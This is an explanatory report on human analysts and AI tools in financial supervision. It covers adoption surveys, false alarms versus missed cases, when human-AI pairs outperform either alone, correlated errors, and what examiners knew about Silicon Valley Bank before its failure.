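# Human Analysts and AI Tools in Financial Supervision: How Each Can Correct the Other's Errors

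## What do financial supervisors do, and where does AI enter?

Financial supervisors check that banks, insurers, brokers and markets follow the rules and stay sound. These public bodies include central banks, securities regulators, insurance supervisors and, in some countries, a single agency for the whole sector. The usual economic argument for them starts with the depositor, who cannot inspect a bank's loan book and would gain little by paying for an inspection that every other depositor could use for free. Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Suptech Work*, follow the economist David Llewellyn in treating supervision as delegation by consumers to an authority that has the expertise and can do the monitoring for everyone at once.

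Analysts do this monitoring. Some study a bank's figures at their desks, while others, called examiners, work on the bank's premises. Many now work alongside new software. The Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the word "suptech" in 2017 for its own supervisory technology, and the term now means any authority's use of innovative technology in supervision. Suptech includes AI monitoring tools, which learn from data or text and flag, score or summarise risks for the authority. Analysts and these tools can both be wrong, but not necessarily about the same banks, so each may be able to correct the other.

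### One bank through a supervisory year

Microprudential supervision is the oversight of individual firms, and it begins with reported data. In an invented example, a mid-sized bank that lends heavily to property developers sends the authority a standard set of figures every quarter on its loans, overdue payments, deposits, capital and income. The authority has to check whether the figures are right. Software has long applied fixed rules to them, such as checking whether the totals add up. An AI tool can also learn what the returns of this bank and its peers normally look like and flag an entry that breaks the pattern. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), contributors from the Inter-American Development Bank list data validation and quality checks among the routines that AI can automate. A flag means only that an entry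 is unusual. A jump in overdue loans may be a typing mistake or the first sign of trouble, and an analyst usually has to ask the bank which.

Next, in off-site analysis, analysts compare the bank's ratios with earlier quarters and with similar banks, and they read its public disclosures, market prices and the news. The authority may also run an early-warning model, which is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the chance of a firm's distress or, for a whole country, of a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank report on emerging and developing economies, describes one authority's tool that searches a bank's credit portfolio for loans on which the bank has recognised too little expected loss. For the property lender, these would be loans to struggling developers that its accounts still show as healthy.

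The off-site work shapes the on-site examination. *AI and the Fed* (Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson, 2025), a study of how the US Federal Reserve could use AI, describes how supervisors first set the scope, timing and staffing of an examination based on the bank's business model, complexity and risk. It suggests that AI could combine financial ratios with examiners' notes and past reports, compute a vulnerability score and recommend a schedule, but it does not test this. Gambacorta and colleagues cite Hirtle and Lopez (1999), who argue that how often examiners should return depends on how quickly the private information from the last visit loses its value.

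Once inside a firm, examiners review internal reports, interview auditors and senior managers, and run their own compliance checks. At the property lender, they might pull a sample of loan files and find that the credit committee keeps waiving its own limits. AI tools can help by scanning minutes and policies for gaps in governance and controls. Examiners also pick up soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into data fields. For example, they may notice that the head of risk falls silent whenever the chief executive speaks.

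The examiners then use their findings to give the bank a supervisory rating, a score for its soundness. The main rating system in the United States is CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). A model's score can inform the rating, but several components, especially management, require judgement.

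Supervisors send the bank written findings with or after the rating. US examiners use letters headed "Matters Requiring Attention" to list the problems the bank must fix, with a more urgent version for problems that cannot wait. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson point out that these letters have to follow templates and keep a consistent tone, which makes them well suited to text-generating AI.

If the bank does not act, the authority can take enforcement action. It can issue formal orders, impose fines, limit dividends or growth and, as a last resort, revoke the bank's licence. Research reviewed by Gambacorta and colleagues suggests that enforcement changes what banks do. Studies by Delis, Deli and their co-authors link enforcement actions to fewer bad loans and lower risk-weighted assets, but find no rise in regulatory capital. Degryse and co-authors (2025) find that even scrutiny short of enforcement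 reduces risk-taking. A supervisor's warning can therefore prevent the event it warns of, which makes supervisors' accuracy hard to measure.

### False alarms and missed cases

An authority can misjudge the property lender by flagging it as unsound when it is sound (a false alarm) or by failing to flag it when it is unsound (a missed case). A false alarm wastes examiners' time and burdens a healthy bank, but a missed case can end in a failure that costs depositors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers far more.

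A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms. Suppose an authority watches 1,000 banks, of which 20 will be in distress within two years, and a tool flags 80 banks, including 15 of those 20. The tool misses 5 cases and raises 65 false alarms, so it classifies 930 banks correctly, or 93%. A tool that never flagged any bank would be 98% accurate but useless. The authority could lower the threshold for flagging a bank to catch some of the five missed cases, but this would normally produce more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and on how many flags the analysts have time to follow up.

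### Markets and the system as a whole

Securities regulators spend more of their effort on trading than on balance sheets. In market surveillance, analysts search records of orders and trades for misconduct such as insider dealing or price manipulation. There are too many trades for analysts to read them all, so software has to select which ones they review. An AI tool may flag an account that bought heavily two days before a takeover announcement. The analyst then has to find out whether the buyer had inside information or was lucky.

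Macroprudential supervision is oversight of the financial system as a whole. It exists because each bank can look safe by itself while all of them depend on the same kind of loan or the same source of funding. If a dozen banks resemble the property lender, a fall in property prices will hurt them all at once. Analysts run stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined downturn, and track signs of slowly building weakness, such as rapid credit growth. AI can search many indicators at once for patterns that preceded past crises, and it can read large amounts of text. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson mention a tool at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority that searches thousands of banks' earnings calls for signs of emerging risk.

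### Predictive models and language models

The tools mentioned so far fall into two groups, predictive models and language models, and the word "AI" in surveys often covers both. Predictive models take in data and produce a number or a category. Developers usually train them on past cases with known outcomes, such as banks that did and did not fail, and the model learns which combinations of figures tended to come before failure. Anomaly detectors are similar but need no record of outcomes, since they learn only what is normal. Language models take in text and produce text, for example to summarise a 200-page risk report, answer questions about it, or draft a letter.

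This difference affects how accuracy can be measured. If an early-warning model gives the property lender a 12% chance of distress, an authority can count how often such forecasts came true over enough banks and years. To judge a summary of the bank's board minutes, someone has to compare it with the minutes and check for important omissions or invented content, because later events won't show whether the summary was good. The two families are also used together, as when a language model turns thousands of documents into scores that a predictive model then uses.

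### How many authorities use AI

Gambacorta and colleagues report that 171 authorities in 107 countries were using supervisory technology (suptech) by 2024, up from 54 in 2022. The Cambridge SupTech Lab produced the count with a partner firm. Some of the rise probably reflects wider survey coverage. The Lab says 139 authorities took part in its 2024 survey, so the 171 must include some that answered only in earlier rounds. A later count by the same group found 197 authorities in 140 countries, according to *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from CGAP, a development partnership housed at the World Bank.

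Suptech includes tools that don't use AI, but the two are easy to confuse. The summary of the CGAP brief reports that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging and developing ones use "AI-powered" suptech, while its main text gives the same percentages for suptech of any kind. An authority may also have a live tool without relying on it much. Gambacorta and colleagues note that only a few authorities describe suptech as integral to their supervision.

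Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026*, a survey by a specialist publisher, found that about three-quarters of responding supervisors use AI, up from about a quarter a year earlier. They use it mostly to summarise and prepare documents, and 45.7% use it for data analysis. The sample is only 35 institutions, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, so 45.7% is 16 authorities and each respondent moves the result by almost three percentage points. If different authorities answered in the two years, that could explain part of the increase, but a threefold rise is hard to attribute to sampling alone.

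Other surveys give a cooler picture because they ask how far adoption has gone. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in a 2026 analysis for S&P Global, report on a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors and their use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or other content. Of these authorities, 36% called it not yet applicable to their work and 30% were exploring it. Another 16% had pilots, 16% had limited deployment, and 2% had sustained deployment. In the Cambridge Centre's survey of 130 authorities, published in April 2026, 20% had reached an advanced stage of AI adoption of any kind. Its breakdown by task shows how little of this was in full operation in the core of supervision (authorities for which a task did not apply are left out):

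| Task | Authorities | AI fully deployed | AI in pilot or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance and misconduct detection | 74 | 7 | 16 |
| Anti-money-laundering supervision | 78 | 8 | 13 |
| Supervision and inspection processes | 108 | 5 | 21 |
| Systemic risk monitoring | 107 | 4 | 17 |
| Prudential, solvency and liquidity risk | 89 | 5 | 10 |

These results are compatible with Central Banking's figure of three-quarters, because an authority whose staff summarise reports with an off-the-shelf chatbot uses AI even if its early-warning system has none. Boeddu and colleagues found a similar pattern among 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies. Many used ordinary generative tools for drafting and summarising, but most were at an early stage with AI in core tasks such as on-site supervision and anomaly detection. None of the 17 African authorities used it for such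 tasks. So language models have spread quickly as office tools, while predictive models that help decide which banks to visit have spread more slowly, largely because of how authorities organise themselves.

### How much of the work AI could speed up

In July 2025, Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson asked how much of the Federal Reserve's work AI could assist with. They matched the Fed's employment records to O*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks, which gave them 7,820 tasks in 360 occupations. They then had a language model follow written instructions to judge whether such a model could at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality. A task scored 1 if a language model alone would be enough, 0.75 if the model also had to handle images, 0.5 if someone would first have to build further software on top of it, and 0 if none of these would be enough.

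Two-thirds of the tasks (5,290) scored 0, while 1,319 scored 1, 1,197 scored 0.5 and 14 scored 0.75, for an average of about 0.25 per task. Yet Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson report scores of 0.52 to 0.55 for the twelve regional Reserve Banks, and in *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, mhsu2112 takes the study to mean that AI could augment roughly half of the Fed's work.

Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson rescaled the occupation scores so that the most exposed occupation, data warehousing specialist, scores exactly 1. A Reserve Bank's score of 0.53 therefore measures the exposure of its occupations relative to that specialist, not a share of anyone's working time. The paper makes the score easy to misread because it multiplies the scores by staff hours and calls the product "AI-augmentable hours".

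Supervision is the largest item in the Reserve Banks' 2024 budget, at 29.5%. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson convert that share into about 13 million working hours by assuming that staff are distributed in proportion to spending. They estimate how many hours of work AI could assist with in open-market operations, Treasury services and cash handling, but not in supervision. They do name examiners among the professions directly exposed to AI, and financial risk specialists score 0.84 on the rescaled exposure measure.

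The instructions to the language model also determined part of the result. They required a score of 0 for any task that needs a high degree of human interaction, that the law reserves for a person, or that consists of gathering inputs for a final decision. Under those rules, interviewing the property lender's managers counts as untouched by AI however good the technology becomes, while drafting the findings letter counts as fully exposed. Nobody timed examiners with and without a tool. The result is best taken as a rough indication of which tasks are paperwork.

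The map also covers only time savings. The halving test assumes that quality stays the same, so it cannot show whether quality would rise or fall. Much of the evidence from practice has the same limit. Fernández and colleagues describe a central bank whose AI agent cut the review of risks at supervised firms from a week to less than a day and raised issues that manual checks might miss, but they do not report how many of those issues turned out to be real. In the CGAP brief, 62% of the surveyed authorities in emerging and developing economies credit suptech with better detection and mitigation of risk. This figure reflects users' opinions of their own tools, including suptech without AI. In the Cambridge Centre's survey, 63% of authorities said they find the value of AI hard to measure.

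A direct test would record analysts' conclusions about the same banks with and without the tool, wait for the outcomes, and count the false alarms and missed cases for each. The counts could still mislead, because if the authority makes the property lender raise capital in time and the bank survives, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. The adoption surveys do not include such a test. They show that AI has spread to many supervisors within a few years, but not whether those supervisors now judge banks more accurately.

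## When do a person and an AI judge better together than either alone?

Augmentation means that an analyst judges better with an AI tool than without it. Complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, means that the two together judge better than either alone. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) express complementarity as the condition that the team's error is smaller than the person's and smaller than the AI's.

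A tool can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The combination was 14 points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone. The same researchers did find complementarity when they ran the same design on photographs of birds: people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

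The right standard depends on what the authority could do instead of pairing analysts with the tool. If the law requires an analyst to decide, augmentation is a real gain, because the analyst decides better with the tool than without it. If the authority could let the tool alone decide which banks to examine first, comparing the pair only with unaided analysts could hide that the pair does worse than the tool.

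### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when a person and an AI complement each other on yes-or-no judgements. Their method needs three records for each case: the person's judgement before seeing the AI's output, the AI's output, and the final decision. Each is right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns.

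In a hypothetical example, an analyst and a model each assess the same 1,000 banks as sound or unsound. Both are right about 700 banks and both are wrong about 50. Only the analyst is right about 100, and only the model is right about 150. The analyst is therefore right about 800 banks in total, and the model about 850. They disagree about 250 banks, and for each one the analyst can accept the model's output or override it. The table shows two possible results.

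| Analyst at first | Model | Final decision | Skilled overrides | Poor overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 700 | 700 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (right override) | 80 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (wrong override) | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 50 |
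| | | **Total right** | **890** | **830** |

The pair beats the analyst alone in both columns, but it beats the model alone only when the analyst's overrides are skilled. With poor overrides, it falls 20 short of the model. The analyst overrides the model 120 times in each column, so an authority that only counted overrides could not tell skilled overrides from poor ones.

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions for complementarity, in which a person and an AI judge better together than either alone. Human correction holds if the person is right more often than wrong when the two disagree and the final decision follows the person. Algorithmic correction is the same condition with the roles reversed. They prove in their first theorem that, if the final decision always follows the shared judgement when the person and the AI agree, complementarity arises if and only if both conditions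 hold.

The pair and the model get the same result wherever the final decision follows the model, so only overrides create a gap between their scores. Each right override adds one to the pair's score and each wrong one subtracts one. With skilled overrides (first column), the pair leads the model by 80 − 40 = 40. With poor overrides (second column), the difference is 50 − 70 = −20, so the pair trails the model by 20. Likewise, the gap between the pair and the analyst depends only on the cases in which the analyst deferred to the model. The pair leads the analyst by 110 − 20 = 90 in the first column and 80 − 50 = 30 in the second.

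The pair can score at most 950, by settling every disagreement correctly. They would not correct the remaining 50 errors, because nobody has a reason to recheck a bank when the analyst and the model agree on it.

When one side is more accurate overall, only one condition needs to be checked. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the model is the better judge, as it is here, and human correction holds, then algorithmic correction also holds. An authority whose tool outperforms its analysts therefore needs to know only whether the analysts' overrides are right more often than wrong.

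That is harder than it sounds. Suppose the analyst rejects the model's output in 60 of the 100 cases where only the analyst was right, and accepts it in 80 of the 150 where only the model was right. In both groups the analyst chooses correctly more often than not, which researchers call appropriate reliance. The pair still gets only 840 cases right, ten fewer than the model alone, because 60 correct overrides do not make up for 70 wrong ones. Cases where only the model is right outnumber those where only the analyst is, so even a modest rate of wrongly rejecting the model produces many errors.

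The pair also cannot do better than either alone by looking only at track records. Always following the more accurate side only matches that side's score of 850. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) that a rule using only the two overall accuracies cannot in general achieve complementarity. The analyst needs some sense of when the model is likely to be wrong about the particular bank.

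An analyst sometimes departs from a judgement shared with the AI, for example by having second thoughts after both have called a bank sound. To account for this, Campagner and colleagues take the departures that turned a shared right answer into a wrong decision and subtract those that turned a shared error into a right one. Complementarity arises exactly when the net gain from overriding the AI and the net gain from deferring to it are each larger than this difference.

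### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues then counted the eight patterns in seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Complementarity appeared in three of the studies, which covered spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions.

| Task | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
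|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy video | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
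| Colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies. In the four where clinicians and AI together did not outperform either alone, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who overrode it wrongly more often than rightly. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less inclined to step in.

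Those four studies' own counts, however, suggest that the clinicians erred mostly by overriding a more accurate system too often. They kept their first diagnosis in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the system, and they wrongly kept it about six to eleven times as often as they wrongly gave it up. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed, was therefore the smaller problem.

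The X-ray study produced the largest gain, about nine percentage points. In 26 cases the clinician and the AI agreed at first but the final decision went against their shared judgement, and 16 of those decisions were wrong. These errors had little effect on the overall result because clinicians were right 45 times and wrong only 9 times when they overrode the AI. But the study recorded only 288 decisions, compared with more than 10,000 for colorectal lesions, where the gain was about three points.

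Both studies that used a real AI showed complementarity, but only one of the five that used a simulated AI did. Researchers who simulate an AI choose what advice appears on each case, so its errors may occur on different cases than a trained model's would. Campagner and colleagues present the studies as illustrations of their theorems, and seven studies are too few to show how often complementarity occurs in medicine, let alone in banking supervision.

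### What experiments find on average

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the best-known attempt to measure how often a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Each result was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A *g* of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium effect.

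People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). The seven clinical studies follow the same pattern.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so these figures are partly out of date. Most of them tested older, predictive AI, and even the newest systems in the sample are several generations behind current ones. The same team has since built a version of the analysis that updates itself, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. In those results, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the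 person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.35).

The newer negative figure is based on a small part of the data, because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies, on two kinds of AI, both found that combining people with AI usually brings augmentation but, on average, not complementarity.

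One possible reason a stronger AI turns a gain into a loss is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the machine, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggested in 2024. But the 1,000 banks show that a loss can appear even if the analyst's skill at making that decision stays the same. In the skilled version, the analyst overrode the model in 80% of the cases where only the analyst was right and in 27% of those where only the model was right.

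Suppose a new model scores 940. The analyst and the model are now both right about 760 banks, only the analyst is right about 40, only the model about 180, and neither about 20. If the analyst overrides at the same rates as before, 32 overrides are right and 48 are wrong, so the pair scores 924, 16 fewer than the model alone. The analyst is as discerning as before but has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil, so the same override habits do more harm each time an authority upgrades its tool.

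Combining people's answers with those of a more recent model can add little accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions of knowledge, factuality, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions and the people's majority answer on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. The best rule for choosing between them by stated confidence scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, because the model's stated confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. These people were not specialists, however, and experienced examiners might catch more of the model's errors.

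Averages also hide clear successes. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock-ordering decisions with suggestions from a language model that used a conventional optimisation program. They did about 10% better than people using the program without the language model or the language model using the program without people, whichever was stronger.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found that people answered questions more accurately when they could chat with an AI. They analysed data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised people's accuracy by 24 points, and that Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% alone, raised it by 16 points. People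 improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and no chance to reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the recommendation did worse than people without it. An early-warning score is also fixed advice, whereas an analyst can question a language model about its summary of a bank's board minutes. Because the two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, the contrast between them does not prove that conversation caused the different results.

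### Errors that both sides share

In the example of 1,000 banks, the analyst misjudges 20% and the model 15%. If their errors were unrelated, both would misjudge the same 3%, or 30 banks. They actually share 50 errors, so their errors are mildly correlated. This error correlation, the tendency of the person and the AI to be wrong on the same cases, limits how many banks the pair can judge correctly. If the analyst also misjudged all 150 banks that the model gets wrong, overriding the model would never be right, and the pair could judge at most 850 banks correctly, the same as the model alone. If they shared no errors, the pair could judge all 1,000 correctly.

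Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, attribute differences between human and AI errors to differences in the information each has and how each processes it. In one of their experiments, people estimated house prices with the help of a model that had only a table of data. When people could also see a photograph of the house, they and the model together outperformed either alone. For the property lender, an examiner's impression of its managers could similarly provide information the tool lacks. If the analyst and the tool both rely on the bank's own quarterly figures, a false figure will mislead both.

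A shared error also makes it hard to know how to use the tool's output. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who can see how often the AI agrees with them but does not know how closely its output tracks the truth. Supervisors often face this problem because they can compare an analyst's view with a tool's output today but may wait years to learn which was right. Byun and Wilder ask when the decision-maker can be sure of doing better with the AI than without it. They call this complementarity, but it is a guarantee of augmentation.

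Suppose the analyst expects the property lender to lose 4% of its loans. From experience, the analyst can predict roughly what the tool will show given this estimate, so only the difference between that prediction and the tool's actual figure is new information. If the tool's figure is higher than predicted, the tool may have picked up real losses that the analyst missed, in which case the analyst should revise the estimate upwards. But both may have relied on property valuations that were too low, a shared error that pushed both estimates up. Then the true loss is lower than 4%, and the analyst should revise downwards. An analyst who doesn't know which explanation is more likely cannot safely revise the estimate in either direction.

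Byun and Wilder prove that the difficulty disappears if the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the tool's output has at least some known minimum relation to the truth. A surprisingly high figure then always points upwards, and a cautious adjustment in that direction is certain to reduce the expected error. If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain exists only if

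γ < δ × *n*

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors (a measure of how strongly they move together), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the tool's output and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. The more the errors overlap, the better the tool or the worse the person has to be for the tool to be safe to use. A good analyst has no safe way to use a mediocre tool that tends to make the same errors.

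The condition is needed because the decision-maker doesn't know exactly how the person's and the tool's errors relate to the truth. With that knowledge, almost any new information in the tool's output would help, even if the errors were positively correlated. An authority that keeps good records of past disagreements and their outcomes can therefore gain from a tool that would be risky to use without those records.

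Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between human and AI errors in real forecasts. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors of people and of the language model GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They then tried prompts such as telling the model to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the human and AI forecasts reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

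The figure of 0.96 probably overstates how alike people and language models think, because an unexpected result on a yes-or-no question adds to everyone's error. The human forecasts were also oddly poor. Their average squared error was 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Even at the lower figure of 0.22, a gain is guaranteed only if the tool is good enough.

AI forecasters have improved since. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute, in its post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, rates several AI systems as accurate as people with outstanding forecasting records. If an analyst and a tool are equally accurate, choosing between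 them at random whenever they disagree would on average match the accuracy of either one, so even a slight ability to tell who is right makes the pair more accurate than either alone. But this works only if they disagree often enough, and equal scores do not show whether they do.

Adding a second AI may not help much. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading language models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations include a model whose forecasts differ from the others'. An authority that checks one language model with a similar one may take their agreement for independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect, and people also make it about their own agreement with a tool.

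### What does not carry over to supervision

The theorems hold for any yes-or-no judgement, including whether a bank is sound. The experiments are harder to apply to financial supervision, because the researchers knew the right answer to every case and a supervisor usually does not.

Bank distress is rare, so an authority may see few cases where the outcome shows whether the analyst or the model was right. If 80 of 120 overrides prove right, the result is hard to attribute to luck, but guessing by coin flip would get at least 6 of 10 right 38% of the time. Outcomes also arrive late. If an authority has to wait two years to learn whether its analysts' overrides were right, it will often have replaced the model by then, and the record will show how well the analysts worked with the old one.

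A correct warning can look like a false alarm once the authority has acted on it, because the action may have prevented the problem. Analysts' decisions to add a warning that the tool did not give therefore tend to look worse than they were. Decisions to dismiss the tool's warning can be tested fairly when the authority leaves the bank alone, because the next two years will show whether the analyst was right.

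Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and they have studied it mainly in courts, where a judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how to compare algorithms with human decision-makers using such data, including when the person knows things that the data leave out. The data may then yield only a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that the recorded data account for which outcomes go unseen, and that among similar cases some outcomes are seen and some are not. Both assumptions are hard to meet in supervision, because examiners step in partly on the basis of soft information that nobody recorded, and an authority is unlikely to leave its most worrying banks alone for the sake of comparison.

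Counting right and wrong decisions also treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose a missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Of the skilled analyst's 80 right overrides, suppose 78 cancel false alarms and 2 catch unsound banks that the model had passed, which prevents 78 + 20 = 98 units of harm. Of the 40 wrong overrides, 30 raise needless alarms and 10 dismiss warnings about banks that later fail, which adds 30 + 100 = 130 units. The pair then makes 40 fewer errors than the model alone but does more harm. A pair that makes more errors than the model can also do less harm, and Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that it may be worth keeping people involved alongside a more accurate AI if those people prevent rare but very harmful errors.

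Some supervisory questions can be answered quickly. If a tool flags loans on which the property lender has recognised too little expected loss, examiners can pull those files and a sample of unflagged ones on their next visit, and settle most of the disagreements within weeks. The authority can then count the eight patterns for loans instead of bank failures, as long as analysts record their own view before they see the tool's output and someone else checks the files.

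## What do human supervisors miss?

Analysts and AI tools can best correct each other when they make mistakes on different cases. Human supervisors can fail in four ways. They can miss a problem because there is more material than they have time to read. They can see it but misjudge how serious it is, often because an earlier good rating or a shared assumption reassures them. Different examiners can judge the same bank differently. And supervisors can judge a bank correctly but act too late. A tool that processes all the material can help find problems that supervisors missed, but it adds little when examiners have found the problem but have not yet acted.

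### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that financed them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021, as clients deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose steeply in 2022, and that year the bank removed the hedges that would have cushioned its income. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money if the bank seemed to be in trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise $2 billion in capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, when California's bank regulator closed the bank.

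The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had supervised Silicon Valley Bank jointly with the state. The Fed published a review of its own conduct in April 2023, and its inspector general published the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* that September. The two reviews show what supervisors knew and when.

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Volatile deposits from a narrow group of clients; weak liquidity management | One finding; liquidity rating stays at 1 (strong) |
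| May 2021 | Growth outpacing risk management | Two findings; management rating stays at 2 (satisfactory) |
| November 2021 | Unrealistic liquidity stress test and emergency funding plan | Six findings, two of them urgent; possible governance downgrade postponed |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board, risk management and internal audit | Three urgent findings |
| June 2022 | Unrealised bond losses among the highest of any bank | Place on a watch list; no interest rate examination |
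| August 2022 | Governance too weak for the bank's size | Management and overall ratings cut to 3; enforcement agreement planned |
| November 2022 | Model predicted rising interest income while income fell | One finding; further downgrade planned for early 2023 |
| December 2022 | Client funds down by $49 billion since January | Memo to senior staff |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses equal to 110% of capital | Briefing for the Fed's governors |

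The Federal Reserve counted 31 findings still open on the day the bank failed, 15 of them more than a year old. Only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates, while 14 concerned technology, data or information security. A witness before the US House Oversight Committee (2023) likened this kind of supervision to management consulting and argued that reform should direct examiners' attention to core financial risks instead of simply making supervision tougher.

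The Fed supervised the bank lightly in the years it grew fastest. Until mid-2021, the bank belonged to the Fed's portfolio of regional banks. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Fed's April review (SVBFG was the bank's holding company), describes one examiner covering interest rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and models, in two to three weeks. Across the Fed, supervisory staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while banking assets grew by 37%. During the pandemic, the Fed cancelled five planned examinations of the bank because it considered the bank low-risk.

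The Fed used a scoring model to plan examinations. In both 2019 and 2020, the model recommended only 50 hours on the bank's liquidity, about 1% of the total hours it recommended. Examiners spent more hours on the bank overall than the model recommended, but one interviewee told the Federal Reserve OIG that the recommended hours were "a detrimental handcuff", and others said the Fed had built the model for much smaller banks.

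AI could most plausibly have helped here by reading every limit report and every set of committee minutes that one person had to skim. But the overstretched examiners did catch a central warning sign. The bank had set limits on the estimated fall in the value of its assets minus its liabilities if interest rates rose, and examiners saw breaches of those limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2020 an examiner proposed an advisory, a mild form of comment. The Fed's reviewers later judged that the bank's weak controls over this risk had warranted an urgent finding.

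### Why the ratings stayed high

Examiners rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong every year from 2017 to 2021. They took good profits as evidence of adequate management, and ample cash and bonds as evidence of safe funding. The Federal Reserve OIG adds that supervisors, like the bank's managers, seemed to presume that loyalty would keep depositors from leaving.

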